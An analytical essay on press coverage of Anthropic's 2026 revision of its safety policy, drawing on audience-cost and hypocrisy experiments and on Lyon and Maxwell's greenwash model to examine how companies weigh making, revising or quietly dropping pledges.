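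The evidence mostly supports the denial. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the original Roadmap goals to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum, so the company had already begun filling in the details of the new policy. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the company refused the Pentagon's terms later in the week of the ultimatum, which would be unlikely if it had just rewritten its safety policy to please the military. In a CNN interview listed in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz also attributed the change to the company's confidence in its product, not military pressure. The Pentagon talks began before the ultimatum, so the dates cannot rule out some influence, but nobody produced direct evidence of it.

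### What the headlines left out

Bloomberg's story did not mention that Anthropic had added anything to its policy, and CNN's did not mention it until the twelfth paragraph. The additions were material because they required new work from Anthropic and gave outsiders something to check. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met one Roadmap goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and comparing the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. This is the company's own account, but critics can compare it with the goal and date that Anthropic had published in advance.

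The stories also made the old policy look firmer than it had been. Engadget described "hard tripwires", and Semafor wrote that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be certain that a model was safe. The policy had required only that risks stay below an acceptable level. None of the seven mentioned the escape clause. Leaving it out made the revision look like a move from an absolute rule to no rule, when Anthropic had replaced one conditional promise with a weaker one. Purnell came closest to the new text, explaining that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead.

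A few outlets made plain mistakes. The headline of City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* is wrong because Anthropic rewrote the policy and kept it in force. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* described pausing as a past practice that the company would now stop, but Anthropic had only promised to pause in a situation that had not arisen. PC Gamer quoted "iterative deployment" as an example of the policy's softer new language, but the phrase is not in the policy.

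Anthropic did pause releases nine months after dropping the promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, by one of the two CNN reporters (Eadicicco, 2026), reports Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The old promise was broader, since it covered training as well as release.

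### What the announcement played down

Anthropic's blog post does not contain the word "pause". In it, the company explains at length why the old approach had run into difficulty, then introduces the central change under the heading "Separating our plans as a company from our recommendations for the industry". A reader who didn't know the old policy well could easily finish the post without realising that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise.

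The changelog also gave little detail about version 3.0. Anthropic's policy requires the company to record there how each version differs from the previous one. For the October 2024 revision, Anthropic described eleven changes under separate headings. For version 3.0, it wrote two sentences, calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and referring readers to the blog post for a summary. Anthropic was franker in the introduction to the policy itself, where it acknowledged that the old version had committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that it was changing this.

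"Drops" was therefore a fair description of the most important change. Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". Anthropic did not hide the change, since company officials were open about it with TIME. But people who relied on the company's own announcement needed journalists to tell them plainly what it had given up.

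AI News shows what coverage might have looked like if every outlet had followed the blog post. Its headline, "Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review, and New Transparency Rules", left out the pause. It also gave external review a prominence that the text hardly justified, since no current model required one. This headline would have misled readers at least as much as Bloomberg's.

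The critical stories also missed some losses. None of the seven reported that Anthropic had moved its promise of stronger security against hostile states into the industry recommendations. Nor did they mention a commitment in the 2025 policy that would have applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers make a similar argument, but only for a considerably more capable model. These changes are harder to explain in a sentence than a broken promise to pause, although they could affect the company's work sooner.

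### OpenAI's revision, and many revisions as one retreat

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI kept its requirements and added an exception, much as Anthropic had already done in its footnote. Anthropic later went further and turned some of its requirements into recommendations. Based on OpenAI's clause, a reporter could accurately write that the company "may adjust" its safeguards, but not that it "drops" them.

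Such differences tend to disappear when a story covers several companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. A panel of seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which the panel called "moving the goalposts".

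Axios did not explain what each of the four companies had changed, or whether the company had announced the change. The story therefore gave Anthropic no credit for explaining its revision, though the reviewers ranked the company first, with a C+. Axios warned readers that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. It printed a reply from the French company Mistral, which had received a failing grade and objected that the index penalised open models, but none from the four companies accused of weakening their commitments.

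Grouping revisions together can still show a pattern that separate stories miss. Each company may have a reasonable explanation for its own change, but four of them have moved in the same direction. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The index cannot confirm this, since OpenAI's revision came ten months before Anthropic's, but it does show that several companies were moving away from the promise to pause.

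Such a story makes it easy to explain everything with a single cause. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit concerned with AI risks, treated version 3.0 as part of a trend among leading developers to weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow", and described the old policy as a promise never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Both claims oversimplify the documents. Anthropic had promised not to release such models without adequate safeguards, and its stated reasons for the change included unreliable tests and security standards that no company could yet meet. By July 2026 it had published four more versions of the policy, each with a redline. Only a comparison of the texts can show whether those amendments continued the retreat or reversed part of it.

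## How framing affects the judgement of a changed promise

A headline such as "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge" hurts the company only if readers think less of it afterwards. The experiments that come closest to testing this are mostly about presidents and members of Congress, and some are about ordinary businesses. Each participant reads a randomly assigned version of a short story and rates the person or business in it. The versions differ only in a detail or two, such as whether a leader gives a reason for changing course, so any gap in the ratings must come from those details. None of the stories are about AI developers, and some of the findings carry over to them better than others do.

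### Presidents who back down

Political scientists use the term audience cost for the support a leader loses by making a public commitment and then backing down. The idea comes from research on international crises, where a threat should be more believable if the leader would lose support at home for not carrying it out. The idea is hard to test on historical cases, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support avoid making threats they might have to withdraw.

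*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used a survey experiment to test how people judge a president who doesn't carry out a threat. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to send troops but never sent them. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, although the United States stayed out in both versions. When people explained their disapproval, 72% cited the mismatch between what the president said and what he did.

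In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) extended the experiment to presidents who promise not to act and then act. They recruited 2,226 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The sample was younger, better educated and more male than the country as a whole. Some participants also read that the president had changed course because of new information.

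| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would send troops | Did not send them | 29% |
| Would send troops | Did not send them, because of new information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent them | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, because of new information | 51% |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, the researchers compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Presidents who gave no reason lost 22 points for making an empty threat (margin of error 16 to 30) and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out (4 to 19).

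The best-known AI revisions, Google's on weapons and Anthropic's on pausing, look more like the broken promise to stay out, because each company had promised not to do something. The 12-point figure is therefore more relevant, but it is also less certain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and again found a penalty for empty threats, but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

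One possible reason for the smaller penalty is that the threat, unlike the promise to stay out, had a clear trigger (the attack continuing). Levy and colleagues suspect that people took the promise to apply only "at this time", so a later change of course did not seem to contradict it outright. They did not test this by varying the wording. If they are right, Anthropic's promise to pause may have been riskier to break than its form suggests, since the company had stated fairly clearly when it would have to stop. Critics would find it much harder to show that a company had broken its word if it had said only that it "may" pause.

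### Compared with a company that never promised

These results don't show that a company that drops a pledge will look worse than one that never made it. The president in the comparison group said the country would stay out and then kept his word, so the 22-point gap is between a leader who broke a promise and one who kept a different promise. Levy and his colleagues point out that people might judge a president differently if he had said nothing. An AI company without a safety framework is usually in that position, because it hasn't announced that it intends to do without one.

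Part of the penalty may also have little to do with inconsistency. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, note that comparing an empty threat with staying out mixes several kinds of disapproval, including dislike of belligerent leaders and doubts about a leader's competence. Dislike of belligerence should not apply to safety pledges, since making one is more likely to win a company praise, but doubts about competence might. Readers of Anthropic's explanation that some of the security it had planned for was "currently not possible" may wonder why it had set that standard.

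How people judge a company that never made a promise depends on what they think the promise would have achieved. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which some participants read that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. Those participants thought less of a president who stayed out from the start, so a president who backed down looked less bad by comparison. Similarly, if the public believed that thorough safety testing was cheap and effective, a company that had never promised it might look as bad as one that had promised it and then retreated.

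People also care whether keeping the promise would have hurt them. Clark found in *Trade Rage* that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down from the threat, apparently because consumers did not want to bear the cost. A customer waiting for a new model might feel much the same about a company that abandoned a promise to pause.

Once a company has made a pledge, though, it can keep it or change it, but it can't go back to never having made it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made a similar objection to Tomz's experiment, which showed that backing down hurt leaders politically but not whether going to war would have hurt them more. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war.

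In the table, 53% approved when the president carried out the threat and 29% when he abandoned it. When he had promised to stay out, 51% approved if he kept the promise and 41% if he broke it. These gaps also reflect what people thought of the war itself, so they only roughly measure the effect of inconsistency. But they suggest that a president usually wins more approval by keeping a public commitment, unless there is a good reason for the change.

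### Giving a reason

New information had the largest effect in the experiment. It raised approval of the president who withdrew a threat from 29% to 65%, 14 points higher than approval of the president who had said he would stay out and did. It raised approval of the president who broke a promise to stay out from 41% to 51%, about the same as for one who had threatened to fight and then fought.

The evidence that a reason can remove the penalty is stronger than the evidence that it can earn a reward. Levy and colleagues took the idea of a reward from an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in which 39% approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information and 33% approved of one who had never got involved. That difference was not statistically significant. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that a justification also reduced the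 penalty Donald Trump faced for backing down, even among his opponents. A reason might therefore work on some of an AI company's critics too.

However, the presidents in these stories had better reasons than most companies do. The new information showed that fighting was not in the country's interest, so carrying out the threat would have been a mistake. Anthropic had some evidence of this kind in its inconclusive safety tests, but the press mostly reported competition as the reason for the change. A rival's progress may show that a promise has become harder to keep, which is different from showing that it was a bad idea. Anthropic's old policy also already included an escape clause for careless rivals, which makes it harder to present them as new information.

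In the stories, military experts also agreed with the president. In a follow-up survey, Levy and his colleagues tested the experts' view and the new intelligence separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. A company could therefore reduce the penalty for changing a promise by having independent specialists support its reasons.

Nobody in the stories disputed the reason given. An article about the Trump experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication, calls this an important caveat. The experiment left out reactions from Congress, the news media and other countries, although people often look to politicians and journalists to decide whether backing down was right. Participants might give a reason much less weight if they had also read a journalist casting doubt on it, as Gizmodo did with Anthropic's denial of a link to the Pentagon.

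A company that quietly drops a promise gives no reason, and people may supply their own. Some participants had read nothing about new information. Among them, those whose president had gone to war after promising to stay out were 8 points more likely to assume he had received new information than those whose president had backed down. So silence does not always lead people to assume the worst. But most people learn of a quiet drop from a reporter or a watchdog group, who will usually have their own explanation.

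### Promises made on moral grounds

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) proposed in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* that people hear a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a practical one, and so object more when a leader abandons it.

Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of fifteen studies in detail. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. In some versions the politician argued from the cost of changing government systems, and in others the politician said it was "a matter of justice". Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides. They judged politicians who had started with a moral argument to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started with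 a practical one. They did not think these politicians any braver for having changed their minds. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought them hypocritical, though slightly less so.

The researchers found the same pattern with business leaders, including a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. Some of the fifteen studies found no significant effect, but the pattern held in the combined data from almost 6,000 participants. Fradera calls the effect modest, so moral language probably makes a bad reaction somewhat worse but is unlikely to cause one by itself.

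The studies that examined leaders' reasons for changing position found that people judged leaders more harshly when the reasons were practical. This is a problem for AI companies because competition is a practical reason, and safety pledges often sound like moral commitments. In one study, when a politician had changed position after a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants still saw hypocrisy but also saw more courage. Inconclusive laboratory results are unlikely to affect readers in the same way, even if they are a good reason to change a pledge.

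Certainty may matter as well as morality. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports research by Jacob Teeny and others suggesting that the more certain people sound about a position, the more they surprise others when they contradict it, and the more hypocritical they seem. This could apply to a purely technical pledge such as "We will not deploy this model without these protections", which contains no moral language but leaves no doubt about what the company says it will do.

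It is also unclear who decides whether a promise counts as moral. In the experiments, the leader decided this by choosing which kind of argument to make. Most of Anthropic's policy consists of technical conditions, yet Karnofsky complained that critics saw any loosening of it as dishonourable. They may have been responding to the company's wider reputation for putting safety first, or to the subject itself, since a promise meant to prevent mass deaths is hard to see as a purely practical matter. If so, a company could not avoid the extra penalty by writing its next pledge in drier language.

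### Hypocrites who admit it

People dislike hypocrisy partly because it creates a false impression. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that someone who condemns bad behaviour signals that they do not behave that way. Their first two studies found that condemning a wrong makes a person seem moral, and does so more convincingly than claiming to behave well. In the third, participants thought less of a character who downloaded music illegally while condemning the practice than of one who downloaded it illegally and flatly denied doing so.

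The fourth study tested reactions to what the researchers called honest hypocrites, people who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants liked them better than ordinary hypocrites and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, judged them no worse than people who did the same thing but had never condemned it.

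This evidence comes closer than the presidential experiments to comparing a company that pledged with one that never did. It suggests that the company that pledged is blamed more if it lets people believe it is still keeping its word, and that it can avoid much of this extra blame by admitting that it is not. The admission does not excuse the conduct itself. Anthropic behaved like an honest hypocrite when it listed its own missed deadlines in October 2024. On this evidence, the best it could hope for was to be judged like a company that had run its tests late without ever promising a date. Admitting a lapse only after critics have exposed it may work less well, because the company has already benefited from the false impression.

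Other research suggests that honesty does not always help. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied people who say that lying is sometimes acceptable, which is what most people believe in practice. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that hypocrisy has drawbacks but that admitting to "moral nuance" is even worse. Unlike an honest hypocrite, who admits breaking a rule he still endorses, a person with a nuanced view says that the rule has exceptions.

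A company revising a safety policy often has to either keep a strict standard and report that it is falling short, or write the exceptions into the standard. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mostly did the second, by stating the conditions under which the company would delay a model. If judgements of lying carry over to safety policies, which is a considerable leap, people could approve less of the more realistic policy than of a strict one that the company expects to break. That would reward companies for promising too much, at least until someone checks whether they kept their promises.

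A company can also warn people in advance that a promise may change. In *Don't try harder*, Mikolon, Quaiser and Wieseke ran a field experiment with 1,254 airline customers and "inoculated" some of them against possible service failures. When something went wrong, these customers' satisfaction fell less than that of the others, and the inoculation did no harm when nothing went wrong. The amendment clauses in AI companies' frameworks are a weak warning of this kind, since they cannot prepare people who never read them. To warn people effectively, a company would probably have to say which promises were at risk and why.

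### Companies that say one thing and do another

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, tested how consumers react when a company's conduct conflicts with its statements about social responsibility, varying which came first. A company seemed more hypocritical when it stated its principles before people learned of the conflicting conduct than when the statement came afterwards. They also found that the statement's abstractness affected how hypocritical the company seemed, and that inoculating consumers beforehand reduced the damage in either order.

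A company that revises a safety pledge made the pledge before it changed course, and people judge that order more harshly than the reverse. A developer faces less risk of criticism if it waits until its practices settle and then writes a policy to match them, though the policy will not have restrained it in the meantime. This gives companies that have not yet published a framework a reason to keep waiting.

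Some evidence suggests that consumers act on such judgements. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with data on 3,308 companies over ten years, and finds that people buy less from companies that falsely claim to be socially responsible. It defines hypocrisy as a form of deception, so the finding applies best to a company that still advertises a safeguard it has dropped, and much less to one that announces the change.

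The result seems to conflict with the study of 2020 emissions targets by Jiang and her colleagues, who found almost no penalty for companies that missed them. The two measure different things, since a company can miss a target it honestly tried to meet, and sales are not the same as share prices or ratings. Attention may also explain part of the difference, because everyone in an experiment reads about the broken promise, usually a minute or two before giving a rating, while the press hardly ever reported the missed targets. An experiment can therefore show how people react once they know about a broken promise, but not how many will find out.

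The wording of the news may also matter. Levy and his colleagues avoided phrases such as "backed down" and "gave up" because they might bias the answers, but headline writers are free to use them. One of the studies by Kreps and her colleagues used mock attack ads that accused an opponent of flip-flopping, and found the usual penalty for abandoning a moral position. But measuring the effect of a harsh verb would take an experiment in which some people read that a company "ditched" its pledge and others read that it "revised" it, with every other word the same.

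### Voters, customers, staff, investors and regulators

Most of these participants were members of the public judging a stranger in a made-up story. Voters may react differently to someone they know. Maryland Today's *Freedom to Flip-Flop* reports on research by Sarah Croco and two colleagues into why sudden reversals, such as Trump's on withdrawing troops from Syria, did not hurt his public approval. An AI company with loyal users might also keep its public approval after a reversal.

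Customers are probably the group most like the participants in the experiments, since many customers are members of the public. But giving a lower rating in a survey has no consequences for the participant, while switching to another AI model can mean rebuilding software or retraining staff. Business customers may also care more about reliability and price than about a promise to pause.

Employees know far more about a changed promise than survey participants do. They may have heard the real reasons for the change, argued about it for months or carried out the policy themselves, so a newspaper's account is less likely to decide their view. They also have more at stake, because those who took the job because of the promise have a stronger complaint than people who have just read about it, and they can resign.

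Even the direction of the effect on investors is uncertain. If investors marked companies down for announcing emissions targets because they expected the targets to be costly to meet, some would presumably welcome the end of an expensive safety pledge, even if they thought the company had behaved badly. Others might trust management less on other subjects.

Regulators can learn more than the public, and they deal with the same companies repeatedly. In the presidential experiments, the fear that other countries would not believe future American promises explained much of people's disapproval. A regulator deciding whether to accept a voluntary commitment in place of a rule has good reason to weigh a company's credibility in the same way. A little evidence suggests that officials respond to such questions much as the public does. Takei and his colleagues cite a study of what makes leaders seem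 resolute, in which results from the American public largely held for members of the Israeli parliament. However, that study was about foreign policy, and a regulator who understands why a safety test failed may be more or less forgiving than a voter.

A company's decision depends on the penalty it expects, which may differ from the one it would suffer. Takei and colleagues asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country had threatened a US military base and then done nothing, and to estimate whether that country's people would approve of their leader. Participants expected approval to be 28.6 points lower than if the leader had never made the threat. The expected drop was nearly the same for a dictatorship (30 points) as for a democracy (27.1), even though people in a dictatorship cannot vote their leader out.

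## How a company weighs openness, silence and making no pledge

At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for best greenwash. BP was promoting its investments in renewable energy without mentioning how much oil exploration it was doing. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, drew less attention from activists. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) take this as a sign that activists are angrier with companies that claim to be virtuous and fall short than with those that never make the claim. A manager who expects the same treatment therefore has a reason to say less.

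Lyon and Maxwell's economic model of this choice shows how the same pressure can make one company more open and another silent. The model deals with environmental results rather than promises.

### Two activities and an activist

The company in the model has two activities, such as two factories. Each has a chance r of being an environmental success, worth u to the company. Otherwise it is a failure, worth a smaller amount d. Investors know r, so they begin with an opinion of the company.

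The manager has probability θ (theta) of learning an activity's outcome before the public does. The manager can publish or withhold the outcome but cannot lie about it, because outsiders can verify whatever the company publishes. The manager wants to keep the share price as high as possible until all the results come out. Investors know this, so when a result is missing, they consider both that the manager may not have it and that it may be bad.

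A manager with only good news publishes it, and one with only bad news keeps quiet. The choice is harder for a manager who knows of one success and one failure, and who can report both, only the success or neither. Lyon and Maxwell call reporting only the success "greenwash". An AI developer would be in much the same position if its new model had passed one safety test and failed another.

When a company reports a single success, an activist investigates. With probability α (alpha), the activist proves that the company was hiding a failure and imposes a penalty P, perhaps by starting a boycott. The expected penalty is therefore αP. Lyon and Maxwell divide it by u − d, the most a company could gain by hiding a failure, to get the ratio η (eta):

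η = αP / (u − d)

The activist never punishes a company for the failure itself, or for saying nothing.

Their main result, Proposition 1, describes what a company with one known success and one known failure does at each level of η. With no penalty (η = 0), it always reports only the success. When η is above zero but below one half, the choice depends on r. Companies with a low chance of success report both results, those in the middle report only the success, and those with a high chance report nothing. Once η passes one half, no company hides the failure every time, though some still hide it some of the time. At η = 1, the expected penalty cancels out the largest possible gain, and no company reports only the success. Companies with r below 1/(2 − θ) report both results, and those above it report nothing.

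### The arithmetic of staying silent

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each outcome (θ = 0.5). The manager knows of one success and one failure. If the manager reports both, investors value the company at 1, because they know every outcome.

If a company with r = 0.5 and no activist reports only a success, investors have to guess about the other activity. There was a 0.25 chance that the manager knew only of one success, which would make the company worth 1.5, and a 0.125 chance that the manager knew of a success and a failure, which would make it worth 1. The first possibility is twice as likely, so by Bayes' rule investors give it a weight of two thirds and value the company at 1.33. This is more than the 1 the company would be worth if the manager reported both outcomes, so the manager hides the failure. With r = 0.8, the value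 is 1.17, and the manager still hides the failure.

With an added expected penalty of 0.6, such as a 30% chance of a penalty of 2, the company with r = 0.5 reports both results if investors expect it to be open. Investors would take a single success at face value and price the company at 1.5, but the expected penalty would reduce this to 0.9, which is less than 1. Saying nothing would be worse still, at 0.67.

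The company with r = 0.8 says nothing. Investors who see no report have four possibilities to consider:

| What the manager knows | Probability beforehand | Probability given silence | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 0.25 | 57% | 1.6 |
| One failure only | 0.10 | 23% | 0.8 |
| Two failures | 0.01 | 2% | 0 |
| One success and one failure | 0.08 | 18% | 1 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.44. Multiplying each by the company's value in that case and adding the results gives 0.56. Dividing that by 0.44 gives the value of silence, about 1.27. This is more than the company would be worth if it reported both results, and slightly more than the 1.2 it could expect from reporting only the success, which investors would price at 1.8 before the expected penalty.

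The next table puts the two companies side by side. In each row, investors correctly anticipate how the company behaves.

| Chance of success | Expected penalty | Report both | Report only the success | Report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | **1.33** | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | **1** | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | **1.67** | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.20 | **1.27** |

A penalty of 0.2 would not have changed either company's choice. With a penalty of 0.6, a company with r between 0.6 and about 0.74 sometimes reports only its success and leaves out its failure. If investors trusted it never to do this, they would believe a single reported success, and the company would gain by leaving out the failure. If they expected it to leave out failures, they would discount the success, and the company would no longer gain. The rest of the time, it reports both results if r is below about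 0.67 and says nothing if r is above that. With r = 0.65, for example, it reports only the success in about 24% of cases and both results in the rest.

### Which companies fall silent

Pressure makes the company with the poorer expected record more open. Investors already expect it to fail, so admitting a failure does it little harm, and reporting a success pleasantly surprises them. The company with the better expected record gains little by reporting a success, because investors already assume it, while admitting a failure would hurt it. Lyon and Maxwell warn activists that they may cause such companies to "clam up".

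If this carries over to AI, the developers most likely to stay silent about mixed results are the ones people already trust on safety. But the effect also depends on how much outsiders think the manager knows. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for the company with r = 0.8, silence is worth only 0.57, because investors no longer believe the manager hasn't seen the results. With the same expected penalty of 0.6, the company would report both results about four times in five and only the success the rest of the time.

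Lyon and Maxwell therefore favour policies that encourage environmental management systems, which track a company's impacts. In their model, a company gains nothing by installing one voluntarily, because good records make its silence look suspicious. By the same reasoning, a developer known to run the same safety tests on every model would find it harder to leave a test out of its report without raising suspicion.

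*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) reaches a similar result with a later model that doesn't include an activist's penalty. In this model, the more a company publicises its environmental work, the more likely outsiders are to examine it, and even a well-run company sometimes comes out badly. Suppose a well-run company passes 80% of the time and a badly run one 40%. If people think there is a 30% chance that the company is well run, the model's formula gives a best level of publicity of 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are already 90% sure, the best level drops to 0.008, because the company has almost nothing left to prove. Data on 1,512 companies show the same rise and fall in publicity, but they cannot establish that the most active companies said little because they feared for their reputation.

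*Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) also explains silence as a way to avoid charges of hypocrisy. In a summary for LSE's business blog, Carlos and Lewis give the example of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, which belonged to a well-known sustainability index for 14 years in a row. The company advertised this in its annual sustainability reports except during two years when it faced an environmental lawsuit over a new campus. It seems to have expected critics to attack the boast. It was not hiding a failure in Lyon and Maxwell's sense, because the lawsuit was public.

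Fear of critics is only one reason companies stay silent. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, compared the emissions cuts that American electric utilities reported to a voluntary government programme with estimates of their real emissions. Many utilities exaggerated their cuts, but many others understated them. Kim and Lyon call the understatement "brownwash" and think managers use it to hide costly environmental work from shareholders, especially when profits are low. They found that outside scrutiny reduced both exaggeration and understatement. So pressure from critics can also lead a company to disclose work it was hiding from investors.

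### From results to promises

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies publish facts that outsiders can check at once. A promise is about the future, so there is usually nothing to verify when a company makes one. The chance of success is also fixed, so pressure changes only what a company says about its record, and the model cannot show whether pressure makes companies behave better.

Lyon and Maxwell's model also simplifies the activist, who investigates every company that reports a single success, whereas a journalist chooses among many possible stories and will probably write about a famous company first. Lyon and Maxwell used a fixed rule because they had no accepted theory of what activists want. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) instead models investors who penalise companies whose past environmental controversies come to light. However, the more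 these investors care about the environment, the more effort companies put into inflating their environmental scores.

The biggest difference for AI pledges is that the activist leaves a company alone once it admits a failure, which journalists did not do when Anthropic announced it was giving up its promise to pause. A calculation about promises should therefore include the harm to the company from open revision as well as from concealment.

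### An illustrative calculation for pledges

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A company is deciding whether to make a pledge that would bring it a benefit B, such as good publicity or easier recruitment. With probability q, it will later have to change the pledge. It can then revise the pledge openly, which does it harm R through bad headlines and lost trust, or drop it quietly. Outsiders detect a quiet drop with probability a. The company suffers harm Q if they do and no harm if they don't.

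The company first considers what it would do if it had to change the pledge. It would do so openly only if R is less than aQ, the expected loss from dropping the pledge quietly. Anticipating this choice, it makes the pledge only if B is greater than q times the smaller of R and aQ.

Let B = 2, q = 0.5 and Q = 10.

| Cost of open revision (R) | Chance of detection (a) | Expected cost of a quiet drop (aQ) | q × the smaller cost | What the company does |
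|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | Pledges, and drops the pledge quietly if it has to |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 2.5 | Makes no pledge |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.5 | Pledges, and revises openly if it has to |

If the chance of detection doubles and nothing else changes, the company no longer drops its pledge quietly, because it doesn't make one. While R is 5, no level of detection will make this company pledge and then revise openly. It pledges and relies on the quiet drop when the chance of detection is below 40%, and makes no pledge when it is above 40%. The company will plan to revise openly only if R falls below B divided by q, which is 4.

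A developer that gains more from a pledge, for example because it recruits on its reputation for safety, would react differently. If the pledge were worth 4 to that developer, it would still pledge with R = 5 and a = 0.6, and it would revise openly. A company with only a 20% chance of having to change the pledge would do the same, since its expected loss would be 1. The same press coverage could therefore lead one developer to revise openly and another to make no pledge.

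A company can also choose a vaguer pledge, which impresses people less but is less likely to need changing. Suppose a vague version is worth 0.6 and has a 10% chance of needing a change. With R = 5 and a = 0.6, it leaves the company 0.1 ahead, while the precise pledge would leave it 0.5 behind. With R = 3, the precise pledge is better again, leaving the company 0.5 ahead rather than 0.3. In this example, harsh treatment of open revisions leads to vaguer pledges as well as missing ones.

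### Penalising a change and penalising its concealment

When a company openly revises a promise, critics' objections to the change can hurt it. If it quietly drops the promise and is found out, their objections to its hiding the change can hurt it too.

In the last row of the table, R = 3, Q = 10 and a = 0.6. If coverage becomes harsher by 2 about every changed promise, R rises to 5 and Q to 12, and the company stops pledging. If it becomes harsher by 2 only about concealed changes, R stays at 3, and the company still pledges and revises openly.

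Openness is the less damaging choice for a company only if Q is greater than R divided by a. If R = 3 and the chance of detection is 60%, Q must be above 5. If the chance is 5%, Q must be above 60, and it is hard to imagine a newspaper story doing that much more damage because a company kept quiet. The press missed nearly all of the emissions targets that companies let disappear, so 5% may be the more realistic chance for an obscure pledge.

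Headline writers often don't distinguish between quietly deleting a commitment and openly revising one. They used "drops" both when Google deleted its promise on weapons without announcing it and when Anthropic announced a revision.

Companies have little reason to behave well if reporters can't tell good conduct from bad. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers that build safe or unsafe products and users who can follow the advice of a careful news outlet or a careless one. Suppose that winning a user is worth 4 to a developer, that safety costs 1 and that every user follows the careful outlet. If the outlet identifies developers correctly 60% of the time, a safe developer earns 1.4 on average and an unsafe one 1.6. At 70%, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 1.2. In the simulations,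 safe development collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when investigations or safety cost too much. The simulated outlets judge whether products are safe, but companies likewise have little reason to announce a revision if reporters treat announced and concealed revisions alike.

The law has long rewarded confession. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) considers people who face a fine if they are caught doing something harmful. With a fine of 10 and a 30% chance of being caught, the expected fine is 3. If the authorities offer a fine of 3, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses, offenders will confess. Breaking the law becomes no more attractive, because it costs the same on average, and the authorities no longer have to investigate the people who come forward.

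For pledges, this suggests that critics could encourage openness by keeping R just below aQ, without making promises easier to abandon. In the example with a = 0.6, R would be just under 6. A company that had already pledged would then revise openly, but one deciding whether to pledge would still decline, since it needs R to be below 4. Kaplow and Shavell's authority also sets both fines itself, whereas dozens of reporters and campaigners decide separately how harshly to treat an AI company, and none can promise leniency on behalf of the others.

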